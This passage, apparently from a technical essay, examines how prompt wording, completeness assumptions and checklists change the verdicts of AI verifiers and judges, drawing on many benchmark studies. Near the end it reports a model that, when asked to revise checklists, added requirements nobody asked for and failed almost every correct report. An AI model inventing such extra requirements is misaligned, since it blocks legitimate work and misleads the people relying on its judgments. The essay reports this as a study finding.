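In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity came from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates for each, and scored the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options, without having it write an answer. In the other method, the model wrote an answer and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether it matched the correct one.

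On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% across the templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge, which must be an error, because twelve scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5 points.) For four small open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 under rigid scoring to 0.92 with the judge, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template.

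The mathematics questions also support the argument, because the rigid method already recognised equivalent expressions there and produced rankings as stable as the judge's.

This is a strong case for average scores but a weaker one for rankings of similar models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation for the same four models was only 0.50 with the judge. The paper's headline figure of 0.90 includes three commercial models, which presumably outscore the small ones under almost any wording.

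The case is weaker still for single answers. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions (52% on GPQA Diamond), the answers were all right or all wrong. The rest were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, and because people did the grading, a scoring program can't have caused the differences. Some answers might have changed without any rewording, since runs can differ even at temperature zero.

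Rigid scoring should matter less in verification, where the prompt can ask for one of two words in a specified place. It also can't easily explain why GPT-5.2 rejected correct proofs under Naik and colleagues' strictest prompt.

### Close variants of easy questions

Newer models are far more accurate, but they still make mistakes when every answer has to be right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change details of the picture. Each model answered every question six times.

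The five best models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. The stricter measure is the chance that four tries at each of the four questions, 16 answers in all, are right:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4},$$

where $c_j$ is the number of right answers among the six to question $j$. This is a severe standard. A model that answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six scores only 5/15, or 33%, for that family. On this measure the five best models averaged 85.8%.

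The variants may have different correct answers from the original, so they are new questions of the same type, and the five models' eleven-point drop cannot be attributed to rewording. The drop is about what four unrelated questions would have produced. If success on each question in a family were independent of success on the others, the family scores would average 83.3%, a little below the actual 85.8%. Requiring four right answers to the *same* question lowers the models' average only from 96.9% to 95.5%.

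Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. If the models had failed because they lacked a skill, such as counting, a model that missed one question would have tended to miss its variants too, and the family scores would have stayed much closer to 95.5%. Some variants were harder than others. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while all the models together made only 11 mistakes on the other three questions.

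Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The other half came from questions with mixed results, where repeating the same prompt could change the outcome. People are not perfectly consistent either. Four people tried each original question, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores do not represent easy questions in general.

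Most of the difficulty came from pictures. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on families with only text and 64% to 89% on those with pictures. The lower figures are more relevant to a finance department that gives its verifier photographs of receipts.

On some questions, rewording no longer changes most models' answers. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave consistent answers to paraphrased questions about values roughly 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so 100% of the time. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared factual questions with questions about opinions and values, and found that the effect of a prompt change depended on the type of question, the kind of change and the model. We therefore can't assume that a result from one kind of question holds for verification.

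### Verifiers compared with an identical rerun

Verification studies have found both stable and unstable results. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) is the most useful of them for separating the effect of wording from noise. Aggarwal and Hu looked for faulty tasks in programming benchmarks, where an AI agent repairs a reported bug and hidden tests grade the repair. Some of those tests are *overspecified*, meaning they reject correct repairs over details the report didn't specify. In one case, the report required only that a date field not crash when given an enormous year, but the test required the exact text "0-0-0".

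Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rate each task from 1 to 4, and flagged a task if both models rated it 3 or higher. They then ran three variations on 138 tasks whose correct classification they knew.

| Prompt | Flags changed from the first run | Overspecified tasks flagged (of 75) | Sound tasks flagged (of 63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, first run | – | 61 | 2 |
| Same prompt again | 6 | 60 | 3 |
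| Original repair added | 5 | 65 | 3 |
| One-paragraph prompt | 9 | 54 | 4 |

Adding the original repair to the prompt gives the judges more evidence but doesn't change which tasks are overspecified. This addition changed no more flags than rerunning the same prompt did.

The one-paragraph prompt changed nine flags, which isn't clearly more than six. But among the overspecified tasks, it lost seven flags and gained none, while the rerun lost three and gained two. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of all seven changes going the same way would be only $2\times(1/2)^7\approx 1.6\%$. An evaluator should therefore look at which verdicts changed as well as how many.

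Many of the rating changes did not affect the flags, because a change from 1 to 2, or from 3 to 4, cannot change a flag. Each judge repeated its earlier rating on about 90% of the tasks in the rerun and about two thirds under the short prompt. Most of the drop in overspecified tasks found came from GPT-6.1 Sol, which found 88% of them with the full prompt and 77% with the short one. Claude went from 83% to 81%.

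However, the short prompt changes more than the wording. It names the four ratings without defining them, so the judges have to decide where "reasonably specified" ends and "mildly overspecified" begins. The missing definitions may be why they found fewer faulty tasks.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, came closer to changing only the wording. Five small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then judged whether their own answers were true or false. One version of the judging prompt asked whether the answer was correct, and the other framed the task as an audit. Phalod read the probability of "True" directly from the model, so no program had to find a verdict in the text.

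The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability of "True" than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. On ARC-Challenge, the wording never changed AUROC by more than 0.026. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the small Qwen-1.5B scored 0.620 with the audit wording and 0.548 with the plain one. The probability the model originally assigned to its answer gave 0.611, so asking the model to judge that answer worked about as well with the audit wording and worse with the plain one.

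This was the largest change among ten combinations of model and question set. Each comparison with the original probabilities has a wide margin of error, about 0.06 either way, from the choice of questions. The result for the larger Qwen-7B changed by only 0.002 on the same questions.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one model, Qwen2.5-72B, check mathematics solutions from 15 models under three prompts, each with a different procedure. The original prompt required an explanation before the verdict, the second required the verifier to solve the problem itself first, and the third required it to grade step by step like a teacher. Under all three prompts, the verifier accepted more of the correct solutions when the problems were easier and caught fewer of the errors when the solutions came from stronger models.

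These findings are about trends, which can hold even if the error rates change. The prompts also ask for slightly different things. The original asks the verifier to identify any mistakes in the response, while the teacher prompt ends by asking whether the answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues' answer key considers only the final answer. If a solution contains a mistake but reaches the right number, the original prompt gives the verifier a reason to reject it, even though the key counts it as correct.

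Their study also shows how a verification procedure can cause errors. GPT-4o rejected a correct answer of 1/3 to a probability problem because it had calculated 1/5. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always solves it incorrectly, choosing one of the two wrong options at random. If it accepts only solutions that match its own answer, it rejects every correct solution and accepts half of the incorrect ones, because they reach the same wrong answer. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A procedure that applied this comparison less strictly could do better with the same model, even though the correct verdicts would be the same.

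### When the verdict ought to change

The wording hardly affected Phalod's smallest model, TinyLlama, on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was 0.372 with one prompt and 0.363 with the other, so with both prompts it usually assigned higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. A verifier can be stable because it is consistently wrong, or because the criteria have little effect on its output.

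Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge model pays attention to the criterion by reversing it. They took 1,000 medical conversations, each with a model's reply and a criterion written by a clinician, and had another model turn the criterion into its opposite, leaving the conversation and reply unchanged. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of the pairs when the reply came from Gemma, and in 32.2% when it came from LLaMA. Choosing verdicts by coin flip would have produced a change in half the pairs, and passing 91% of replies at random would have produced one in about 16%.

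Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct. If "advises the patient to see a doctor" becomes "advises the patient not to see a doctor", a reply that never mentions doctors meets neither criterion. Only a strict negation reverses every correct verdict. Bagaria and colleagues reviewed the reversed criteria by hand, but this doesn't guarantee that each one was a strict negation. A judge may also have trouble with the negation itself.

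A second experiment avoided this difficulty by keeping the criterion fixed and having a model write one reply meant to meet it and one meant to violate it. The judge gave the two replies the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some replies may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, but a great many would have to be faulty to explain the other 62.3%.

The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, and it did better than chance. This is weaker evidence of inattention, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criterion.

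Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 may respond to such reversals far better. But they still sometimes miss a detail that has changed. In 8% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, the model missed such a detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

Harding and Sharadin's idea that output should change only when something relevant changes therefore applies to prompts as well as to items. The finance department can test both parts of this idea. First it rewords the question, which should change no more verdicts than an identical rerun does. Then it lowers the hotel limit from 150 to 120 euros. Every previously compliant claim with a hotel night that cost between 121 and 150 euros should now fail.

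| Verifier | Verdicts changed by the rewording | Verdicts changed by the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fails every claim | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Makes no mistakes | 0% | 100% |

If the department tests only the rewording, the verifier that fails every claim looks as good as the one that makes no mistakes. The department should also include compliant claims whose hotels all cost less than 120 euros, which must still pass under the lower limit. Without these claims, a model that had merely become stricter about everything would seem to have understood the new rule.

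## Completeness assumptions: when missing evidence counts against a claim

The hotel limit applies when there is a bill in the file. If there is no bill, another sentence in the expense prompt applies: "If a document is not in the file, assume that it does not exist". A rule like this is a *completeness assumption*, which determines whether a fact missing from the evidence counts as false or as unknown.

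Database researchers worked out such rules in the 1970s. An airline timetable doesn't list flights that don't exist, but a traveller who finds no direct flight from Bergen to Turin concludes that there isn't one. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called the principle behind this inference the *closed-world assumption*: if a simple positive statement can't be proved from the database, assume that it is false. Under the *open-world assumption*, only what follows from the database counts as an answer, so whether the flight exists remains an open question.

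Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, came to a similar idea in computing. A program may infer "not P" once every possible way of proving P has failed. Clark showed that every conclusion reached this way follows from a *completed* database, in which the rules for each property are read as "if and only if" instead of "if", so that they cover all the ways of having it.

Reiter showed that the closed-world assumption can lead to contradictions. If a form states that Ana or Ben approved a trip, it doesn't prove that either one in particular did, so the assumption makes both statements false, which contradicts the form. Databases that contain only plain facts and rules with a single conclusion don't have this problem. As artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains, adding facts never removes a conclusion in ordinary logic, but it can remove one drawn from the absence of evidence.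 For example, a verifier may correctly fail a claim because a receipt is missing, then have to pass it once someone adds the receipt.

### One service, three rules

Few real records are complete about everything. Under the *local closed-world assumption*, a missing fact counts as false only if the record is declared complete for facts of that kind.

Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, define all three assumptions precisely enough for a program to work out the correct answer. Let $F^+$ be the facts that a record states, $F^-$ the statements that it explicitly denies, and $R$ a set of rules. $\mathrm{Cl}_R(F^+)$ contains the stated facts and everything that the rules derive from them. The question is whether a property $P$ holds of a thing $e$, and $C$ is the set of properties for which the record is complete. The answer is

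$$
\begin{cases}
\text{true} & \text{if } P(e)\in \mathrm{Cl}_R(F^+),\\
\text{false} & \text{if not, and } P(e)\in F^-,\\
\text{false} & \text{if neither, and } P\in C,\\
\text{unknown} & \text{in all other cases.}
\end{cases}
$$

This is the open-world assumption if $C$ is empty, the closed-world assumption if $C$ contains every property, and a local closed-world assumption if $C$ contains only some properties.

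In one scenario, the record shows that a piece of software called Service F passed its unit tests. A rule allows a service to deploy to production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The record contains nothing about approval, and the question is whether Service F may deploy.

The rule requires both conditions and the record establishes only one, so permission to deploy does not follow. Nothing in the record rules it out either, so the answer depends on whether the record is assumed to be complete.

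| Assumption | What the record is complete for | May Service F deploy? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world | Nothing | Unknown |
| Closed-world | Everything | No |
| Local closed-world | Approvals and permissions to deploy | No |
| Local closed-world | Test results only | Unknown |

The first three rows are the versions in the benchmark. The fourth shows that "local" does not determine the answer until someone specifies what the record is complete for.

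If the record is complete for approvals but not for permissions to deploy, Service F definitely lacks approval. Whether it may deploy is still "unknown" under the definition above, because the rule uses "if" rather than "only if", and something else, such as an emergency procedure, might also give permission. Most people would nevertheless conclude that it may not deploy. Clark's completion supports that conclusion by treating the stated route as the only one. A prompt writer who wants the answer to be "no" can write "only if" in the rule.

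### Complete records, complete checks and complete reports

"Complete" can also describe how thoroughly a verifier checks a claim, which is separate from whether the record has gaps. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses "closed-world assumption" for a standard under which a verifier accepts a claim if and only if the evidence supports every part of it. Its "open-world" verifier accepts a claim unless the evidence contradicts some part. In the terms of the expense prompt, both are acceptance rules.

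Liu and colleagues' closed-world standard and Reiter's can give opposite verdicts. For example, a verifier might check the claim "Service F passed its tests and has no incident note" against a record that shows the tests passed but never mentions incident notes. Under Reiter's assumption, the lack of proof of an incident note means there is none, so the claim holds. Under Liu and colleagues' standard, the verifier must reject the claim because nothing in the record supports its second half. The instruction "apply the closed-world assumption" is therefore ambiguous even to a reader who knows the term.

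Liu and colleagues suspected that models often check only the most prominent part of a claim. They wrote false claims in which that part was well supported and the error was elsewhere, often in a relation between two pieces of evidence. On scientific charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of ordinary false claims but only 60.6% of these. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 92.5% and 87.7%. The models may have skipped the less prominent parts or failed to combine the evidence. Either way, the evidence contradicted the claims, so accepting them was wrong whether or not missing evidence counts against a claim. Telling Gemini to apply the closed-world standard made it more likely to reject true claims as well as false ones.

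A *complete report* requires no completeness assumption. When a CONSORT item requires an article to state something, the model needs the whole article to check whether the statement is there, but it doesn't need to determine what happened in the trial. Similarly, an empty file is enough to establish that the file contains no receipt, but not that the hotel never issued one.

### A prompt that leaves the rule out

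Suppose a team gives a model the record on Service F and asks whether the service may deploy, without saying how to treat missing facts. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) argues that a record alone can't determine whether a missing fact is true. In its example, a database records that Lou Seal is the mascot of the San Francisco Giants but not that the team last won the World Series in 2014. The database would be the same whether the missing fact were true or false. A method that uses only the database must therefore treat the claim the same way in both cases, and whether it keeps or rejects the claim, it will be wrong in one of them.

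For Service F, in the first world, a manager might have approved the deployment by email without anyone entering the approval in the record. In the second, nobody approved the deployment. A guarantee that the record is complete rules out the first world, and the paper makes an exception for such guarantees.

When the prompt omits the rule for missing evidence, "no" can be a better answer than "unknown", even though "unknown" claims less. People regularly treat records as complete without being told to, as the traveller does with the timetable. If a company's deployment system logs every approval automatically, "no" is the sensible answer, and "unknown" would send someone looking for an approval that does not exist. Because the prompt leaves the task underspecified, a test that uses it partly measures which assumption the model makes by default.

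The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose that a share $s$ of the test items turns on a missing fact, and that the model answers the other items with accuracy $a$. On items with a missing fact, it says "no" in a share $d$ of cases and "unknown" in the rest. Its score depends on which answer key the evaluator had in mind:

$$
S_{\text{closed}}=(1-s)a+sd,\qquad S_{\text{open}}=(1-s)a+s(1-d).
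$$

The two scores differ by $s(2d-1)$, where $s$ is the share of items that depend on a missing fact and $d$ is the share of those items the model answers "no". If $s$ is 0.4, $d$ is 0.8, and the model gets 95% of the other items right, the same answers score 89% with one answer key and 65% with the other. Two models with equal reasoning ability can also score 24 points apart if one has the opposite default.

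### When the prompt states the rule

Stating the rule removes this ambiguity, and Belardinelli and colleagues' benchmark tests whether models then follow it. The benchmark has 320 scenarios from eight areas, including hospital access, procurement and cloud deployment. Each scenario appears under all three assumptions, which makes 960 questions. The facts, rules and question stay the same, but each version of the prompt states a different assumption and lists the properties for which the record is complete.

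In 192 of the scenarios, which the benchmark calls core scenarios, the correct answer depends on the assumption. The other 128 are controls, where the answer never changes because the record either proves or explicitly denies the statement. A scenario counts as solved only if the model answers all three versions correctly. The table gives averages over three runs at temperature zero.

| Model | Correct answers, all questions | Core scenarios solved | Correct under the local assumption when the missing fact counts as false |
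|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has an overall accuracy of 93.61% but solved only 77.43% of the core scenarios. It made about 61 mistakes per run, all in core scenarios. The 384 control answers, all correct, raise its accuracy from 89.4% on the core questions to 93.6% overall. Scoring by scenario lowers the result because a single mistake fails a scenario, and the 61 mistakes were spread over 43 of the 192 core scenarios.

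The grouped score would be low even if the mistakes had nothing to do with completeness. A model that got each core question right 89.4% of the time, independently of the others, would solve about 71% of the scenarios. The distribution of the mistakes is stronger evidence. About 36 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 61 mistakes were on the 96 questions in which the local assumption makes a missing fact false. It made none on the 96 local questions in which the missing fact stays unknown. The pattern is even clearer for Mistral Medium, which made about 41 of its 42 mistakes on the first set of questions. It could follow "everything is complete" and "nothing is complete", but often answered "unknown" when it had to find the property on a list.

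A program that always treats missing facts as unknown would get 70% of all questions right and solve none of the core scenarios. Llama 4 Scout did barely better than that overall. (The paper also mentions a fixed strategy that scores 90% overall while solving no core scenario. That is impossible, since at least one mistake in each of 192 scenarios limits the overall score to 80%.)

Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, solved nearly everything, so it is unlikely that the questions are mislabelled or the instructions incomprehensible. The other models' mistakes are therefore mostly due to the models themselves. But Belardinelli and colleagues tested only one wording of each assumption, in a formal style with lists of properties and facts. A different wording or a more careful choice of settings might have helped DeepSeek V4 Pro. At temperature one, its share of solved core scenarios fell to 61.1%,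 while its overall accuracy fell by only three points.

The researchers also used the same scenarios for different tasks. In one variant, the model could approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for more information in 21.8% of the cases where the complete record already justified a denial. In another variant, the list of properties for which the record was complete changed during a conversation. When the whole record became complete, all six models correctly switched from "unknown" to "false" in nearly every case. When the list then shrank but still covered the property in question, Llama 4 Scout wrongly returned to "unknown" in 97.3% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4%.

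The direction of a model's errors can also depend on the set-up. In the basic test under the local assumption, DeepSeek V4 Flash leaned toward "unknown". It missed half of the cases where it should have said "false" and none where it should have said "unknown". In a variant with two sources, one complete for certain properties and one partial, it leaned the other way. It treated absence from the partial source as proof of falsehood in 29.7% of the relevant cases and ignored absence from the complete source in only 4.7%. Calling even a single model generally too cautious or too quick to say "false" would therefore be a mistake.

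### When the model has to recognise a complete source

Most documents don't state which properties they cover completely, so a reader has to work that out from the kind of document. Min and colleagues test this with CROWN-QA, the set of questions that includes the conference titles. Its main part is 2,500 pairs. The two members of each pair have the same question and the same facts, which omit the fact being asked about, and differ only in how the source is described. The correct answer is "no" for the member whose source completely covers the question and "unknown" for the other.

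Let $S(q)$ be the scope of the question and $S(E)$ the scope of the evidence. Absence from the evidence justifies a "no" only if the evidence is complete for $S(E)$ and $S(q)\subseteq S(E)$. Half the pairs violate the first condition (for example, the evidence is a list of search results), and the other half violate the second (for example, the evidence is a complete index of the wrong track).

*Over-closure* is answering "no" when the evidence leaves the question open. *Under-closure* is answering "unknown" when the evidence justifies a "no". Which of these errors causes false acceptance and which causes false rejection depends on the claim. For example, a verifier that over-closes accepts "no such paper exists" and rejects "the traveller had approval", both without proof.

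The researchers tested three fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5, under seven prompts. The bare prompt asks whether the absence justifies a negative answer. The next four add the rule that "no" requires evidence that is complete for the exact scope of the question, and three of these also include a further instruction. The last two replace the rule with a form on which the model describes the question's scope and the evidence's coverage, then states whether the evidence covers the question.

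Each cell gives the over-closure rate followed by the under-closure rate, in percent.

| Prompt | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, reason step by step | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, answer "unknown" if unsure | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, then review the first answer | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
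| Form | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Form, reason step by step | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

With the bare question, all three models over-closed more than they under-closed. Many of the later prompt changes only replaced one type of error with the other. When Qwen was also told to answer "unknown" if unsure, its over-closure halved but its under-closure more than doubled, leaving its balanced accuracy slightly lower than with the rule alone. Asking the models to review their first answers moved Qwen further toward "unknown" and Gemma further toward "no". An evaluator who tried the review instruction on only one of these two models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

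Min and colleagues' own figures show that prompting can reduce these errors, although they conclude that it redistributes them rather than removing them. The rule lowered both of Qwen's error rates. With step-by-step reasoning added to the rule, Haiku's under-closure fell from 19.6% to 7.8% with no increase in over-closure, and Gemma's over-closure fell by about 20 points with no increase in under-closure. Still, no prompt came close to eliminating both errors in any model.

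The remaining errors were concentrated in particular questions. CROWN-QA conveys a source's coverage in four ways. The next table shows how often Haiku and Qwen answered both members of a pair correctly when one source was complete and the other partial.

| How the text conveys coverage | Haiku, bare question | Haiku, rule and reasoning | Qwen, bare question | Qwen, rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
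| States it outright | 38.0% | 100.0% | 45.4% | 94.9% |
| Paraphrases it | 30.4% | 99.4% | 36.7% | 97.1% |
| Implies it by the kind of source | 9.3% | 15.1% | 12.5% | 8.7% |
| Mentions a complete source that doesn't settle the question | 26.6% | 75.6% | 17.3% | 33.3% |

In the third row, the only clue to whether a source is complete is a phrase such as "master index" or "highlights digest". One pair lists the same three titles from an invented conference and asks whether the conference published a paper on "structured prompt plans". The list justifies a "no" only when it is described as a master index. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku answered correctly for 92.9% of the complete sources and 22.1% of the partial ones.

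Partial sources like these account for almost four fifths of Haiku's over-closure errors under that prompt, but only an eighth of the questions whose correct answer is "unknown".

The models mostly gave the intended answer for the master index, although one could object that the sentence about it doesn't say that it lists only these three titles. They failed on the digests, bulletins and activity feeds, where the correct answer is hardest to dispute. Min and colleagues say that models often recognise implicitly complete evidence, but this gives some models too much credit. With the bare question, Gemma said "no" every time, so its scores of 100% on the implicitly complete sources and 0% on the partial ones are no sign that it recognised which sources were complete.

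The forms give a hint about what goes wrong. A script identified the first incorrect field in each wrong form, and this was most often the description of the evidence's coverage, in 45% of Haiku's errors, 50% of Qwen's and 72% of Gemma's. This fits the trouble with digests, though what a model writes on a form may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Min and colleagues also built 533 sets of three questions from real conference proceedings and drug labels. With the rule alone, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, while Gemma answered "no" to all but one. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 50% on the same prompt and questions. With step-by-step reasoning, all three models did well on indexes that were complete but too narrow in scope, but Haiku recognised only 27.8% of the incomplete title lists and Gemma 3.4%. On drug-label summaries, which state that they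 leave information out, Haiku got 85.0% right and Gemma 100%. None of the three was a leading model in late 2026, and stronger models may well read a phrase like "highlights digest" correctly.

### Writing the rule into a fact-checking prompt

An evaluator can avoid much of this trouble by stating in the prompt how to treat missing evidence. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and then checked samples of them. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, compared individual claims with Wikipedia or pages from selected websites and could answer "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient".

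The prompt makes the open-world assumption explicit: "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence." If the evidence doesn't mention something, the verdict must be "insufficient". A claim counts as refuted only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts it. The prompt then gives three worked examples. If a claim says that a school opened in 1920, evidence that it opened in 1850 refutes the claim, but evidence that says only that the school is in Paris is insufficient. Evidence that doesn't mention an alleged influence on the curriculum is also insufficient.

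The program that reads the verdicts enforces the rule a second time. If the model answers "refuted" but explains that the evidence "does not mention" the point, the program changes the verdict to "insufficient". It changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

For articles by gpt-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of claims were supported, 30.5% were insufficient and 1.2% were refuted. Under a closed-world rule, which counts missing evidence as refutation, nearly 32% of claims would have been labeled false. The distortion would have been greater for more obscure subjects, because the unverifiable share rose from 4% to 43% as the articles moved further from the starting topic, while the refuted share stayed below 2%. Thinner coverage in Wikipedia would therefore have been mistaken for worse writing by the model.

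The checker still made errors with the explicit rule. In a sample of its verdicts based on Wikipedia, a human annotator agreed with 93.9% of the "insufficient" verdicts but only 81.8% of the "refuted" ones. (The paper reports that the annotator classed 24 claims in this sample as refuted, which can't be right if they agreed with 27 of the checker's 33 refuted verdicts.) Saeed and Razniewski attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of telling a contradiction from a lack of mention, which is the distinction the rule addresses.

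A blanket open-world rule also misses some legitimate refutations. If an article claims that someone won a prize, and the evidence includes the full list of winners without that name, the claim is false. Under the LLMpedia prompt, a model would classify it as insufficient because no sentence contradicts it. That loss is acceptable for an encyclopedia, where such lists are a small part of the evidence, but the rule would be wrong for deployment approvals.

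### The model's mistake or the prompt's

A wrong answer is the model's mistake if the prompt states the rule and says what the record covers, as it did when DeepSeek V4 Pro failed under the local assumption. If the prompt states no rule and nothing in the record or its description indicates what the record covers, the fault is in the prompt, because the model could not have worked out which answer the evaluator wanted.

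Adding only the rule is a useful test between these extremes. With the bare question, Haiku answered both members correctly in 38.0% of the pairs that state the source's coverage outright. The rule alone raised this to 97.8%, so most of those errors came from the prompt. For the pairs that only imply coverage, the rule raised the figure only from 9.3% to 10.6%. Even with the rule in the prompt for handling partial sources, Haiku did not treat a highlights digest as one. That is a failure of the model, although stating in the prompt that the digest is incomplete could easily have prevented it.

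A competent reader may still be unable to infer whether missing evidence counts against a claim. A good clerk has learned on the job whether the company logs every approval, or can ask. A model that must choose between "pass" and "fail" has no such experience and no way to ask, and its prompt may not include an answer that fits the evidence.

A model can also follow the prompt perfectly and be wrong about the world. Suppose a manager approved Service F by email, but the email is missing from the record and the prompt says the record is complete. "No" is the correct verdict under the prompt, so the service is held up even though it was approved. Scoring against the prompt's rule would count the verdict as right, while scoring against the facts would count it as the model's error, even though the prompt writer's false statement caused it.

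The finance department's sentence about missing documents has this weakness. It is sensible for receipts, which travellers must put in the file. But if managers record their approvals in a different system, an approval missing from the file is weak evidence that the manager didn't give it. A local rule would treat the file as complete for receipts only. The prompt would then need a third verdict, "check with the manager", for claims with every receipt but no approval on file, which it currently fails.

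## Checklists: which checks are listed and how they are combined

Suppose the file does contain every receipt and every approval. The verdict still depends on the checks in the prompt. A *checklist* is a list of separate yes-or-no checks that the model answers before or instead of giving an overall verdict. The finance department could change its list of three in four ways:

- Asking for a business reason for every taxi changes what the checks require.
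- Turning "Did every hotel night cost 150 euros or less?" into "Is it true that no hotel night cost more than 150 euros?" changes only the phrasing.
- Splitting the receipts check into one for hotels and one for everything else changes the number of checks, though a claim needs the same documents as before.
- Letting a claim pass with one "no" changes the aggregation rule.

People might call any of these a change to the checklist's wording, but their effects differ enormously.

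### What the checks require

In October 2026, Asgari and colleagues varied these features while keeping the judged reports the same. They invented 12 cloud computing systems, each with an inventory of its settings and two planted security problems. They wrote 24 correct reports and 48 with a single flaw, such as a missed problem, an invented one or an exaggerated consequence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged each report against the inventory of the system it described.

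The researchers wrote six checks for each system, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another twelve after seeing only the inventory. The table gives the share of correct reports that passed when the same checks were laid out in three ways.

| Checks | Yes-or-no list | One paragraph | Each check scored from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve model-written | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

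Both lists caught every flawed report in every layout. Changing the judge to Claude Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5 made little difference either. The hand-written list passed 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports, and the model-written list passed 0% to 4.2%. There were only 24 correct reports, so one report changes the pass rate by about four percentage points, and the small differences could be chance. All three judges are Claude models, and judges from other companies might differ more.

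In one of the systems, anyone on the internet can read a set of payroll files, and the account that holds them keeps no log of who reads them. A correct report names both problems. But one of Opus's checks also requires a recommendation to make the files private, and another requires a mention of missing safeguards such as locks on the accounts. The researchers considered the recommendation and the mention optional, so a report without them fails even though it is correct by the researchers' standard.

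The comparison between human and model authors is unfair because the people who wrote the six checks had also planted the problems. They knew exactly what separated a correct report from a flawed one, while Opus had to guess. The missing locks are in the inventory, and nobody had told Opus that a report could leave them out. A careful person with the same instructions might have required them too.

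A later result supports this reading, because Opus could write usable checks once it had seen the standard applied. Opus also wrote the checklist mentioned earlier that passed only 5.6% of correct reports. That checklist had about eight checks per system, and the researchers tested it on a larger set of reports. They then showed Opus 36 reports labeled "pass" or "fail" and had it revise the list. The new version passed 80.6% to 83.3% of correct reports and still caught the flawed ones.

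Revising good checklists without labels made them worse. When Opus reviewed the hand-written checks for gaps and ambiguities over four rounds, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, mostly because Opus added requirements, such as that reports recommend fixes. Letting a model write its own test reports didn't help. In one run that did this, the judge gave the intended verdict on at least 71 of 72 test reports in every round, but the checklist still failed nearly every correct report in the real set, because the model had written the tests to the same mistaken standard as the checks.

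Checks written by people can still be poor. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that even checks that made evaluations worse often overlapped with human-written ones.

### Every check must pass

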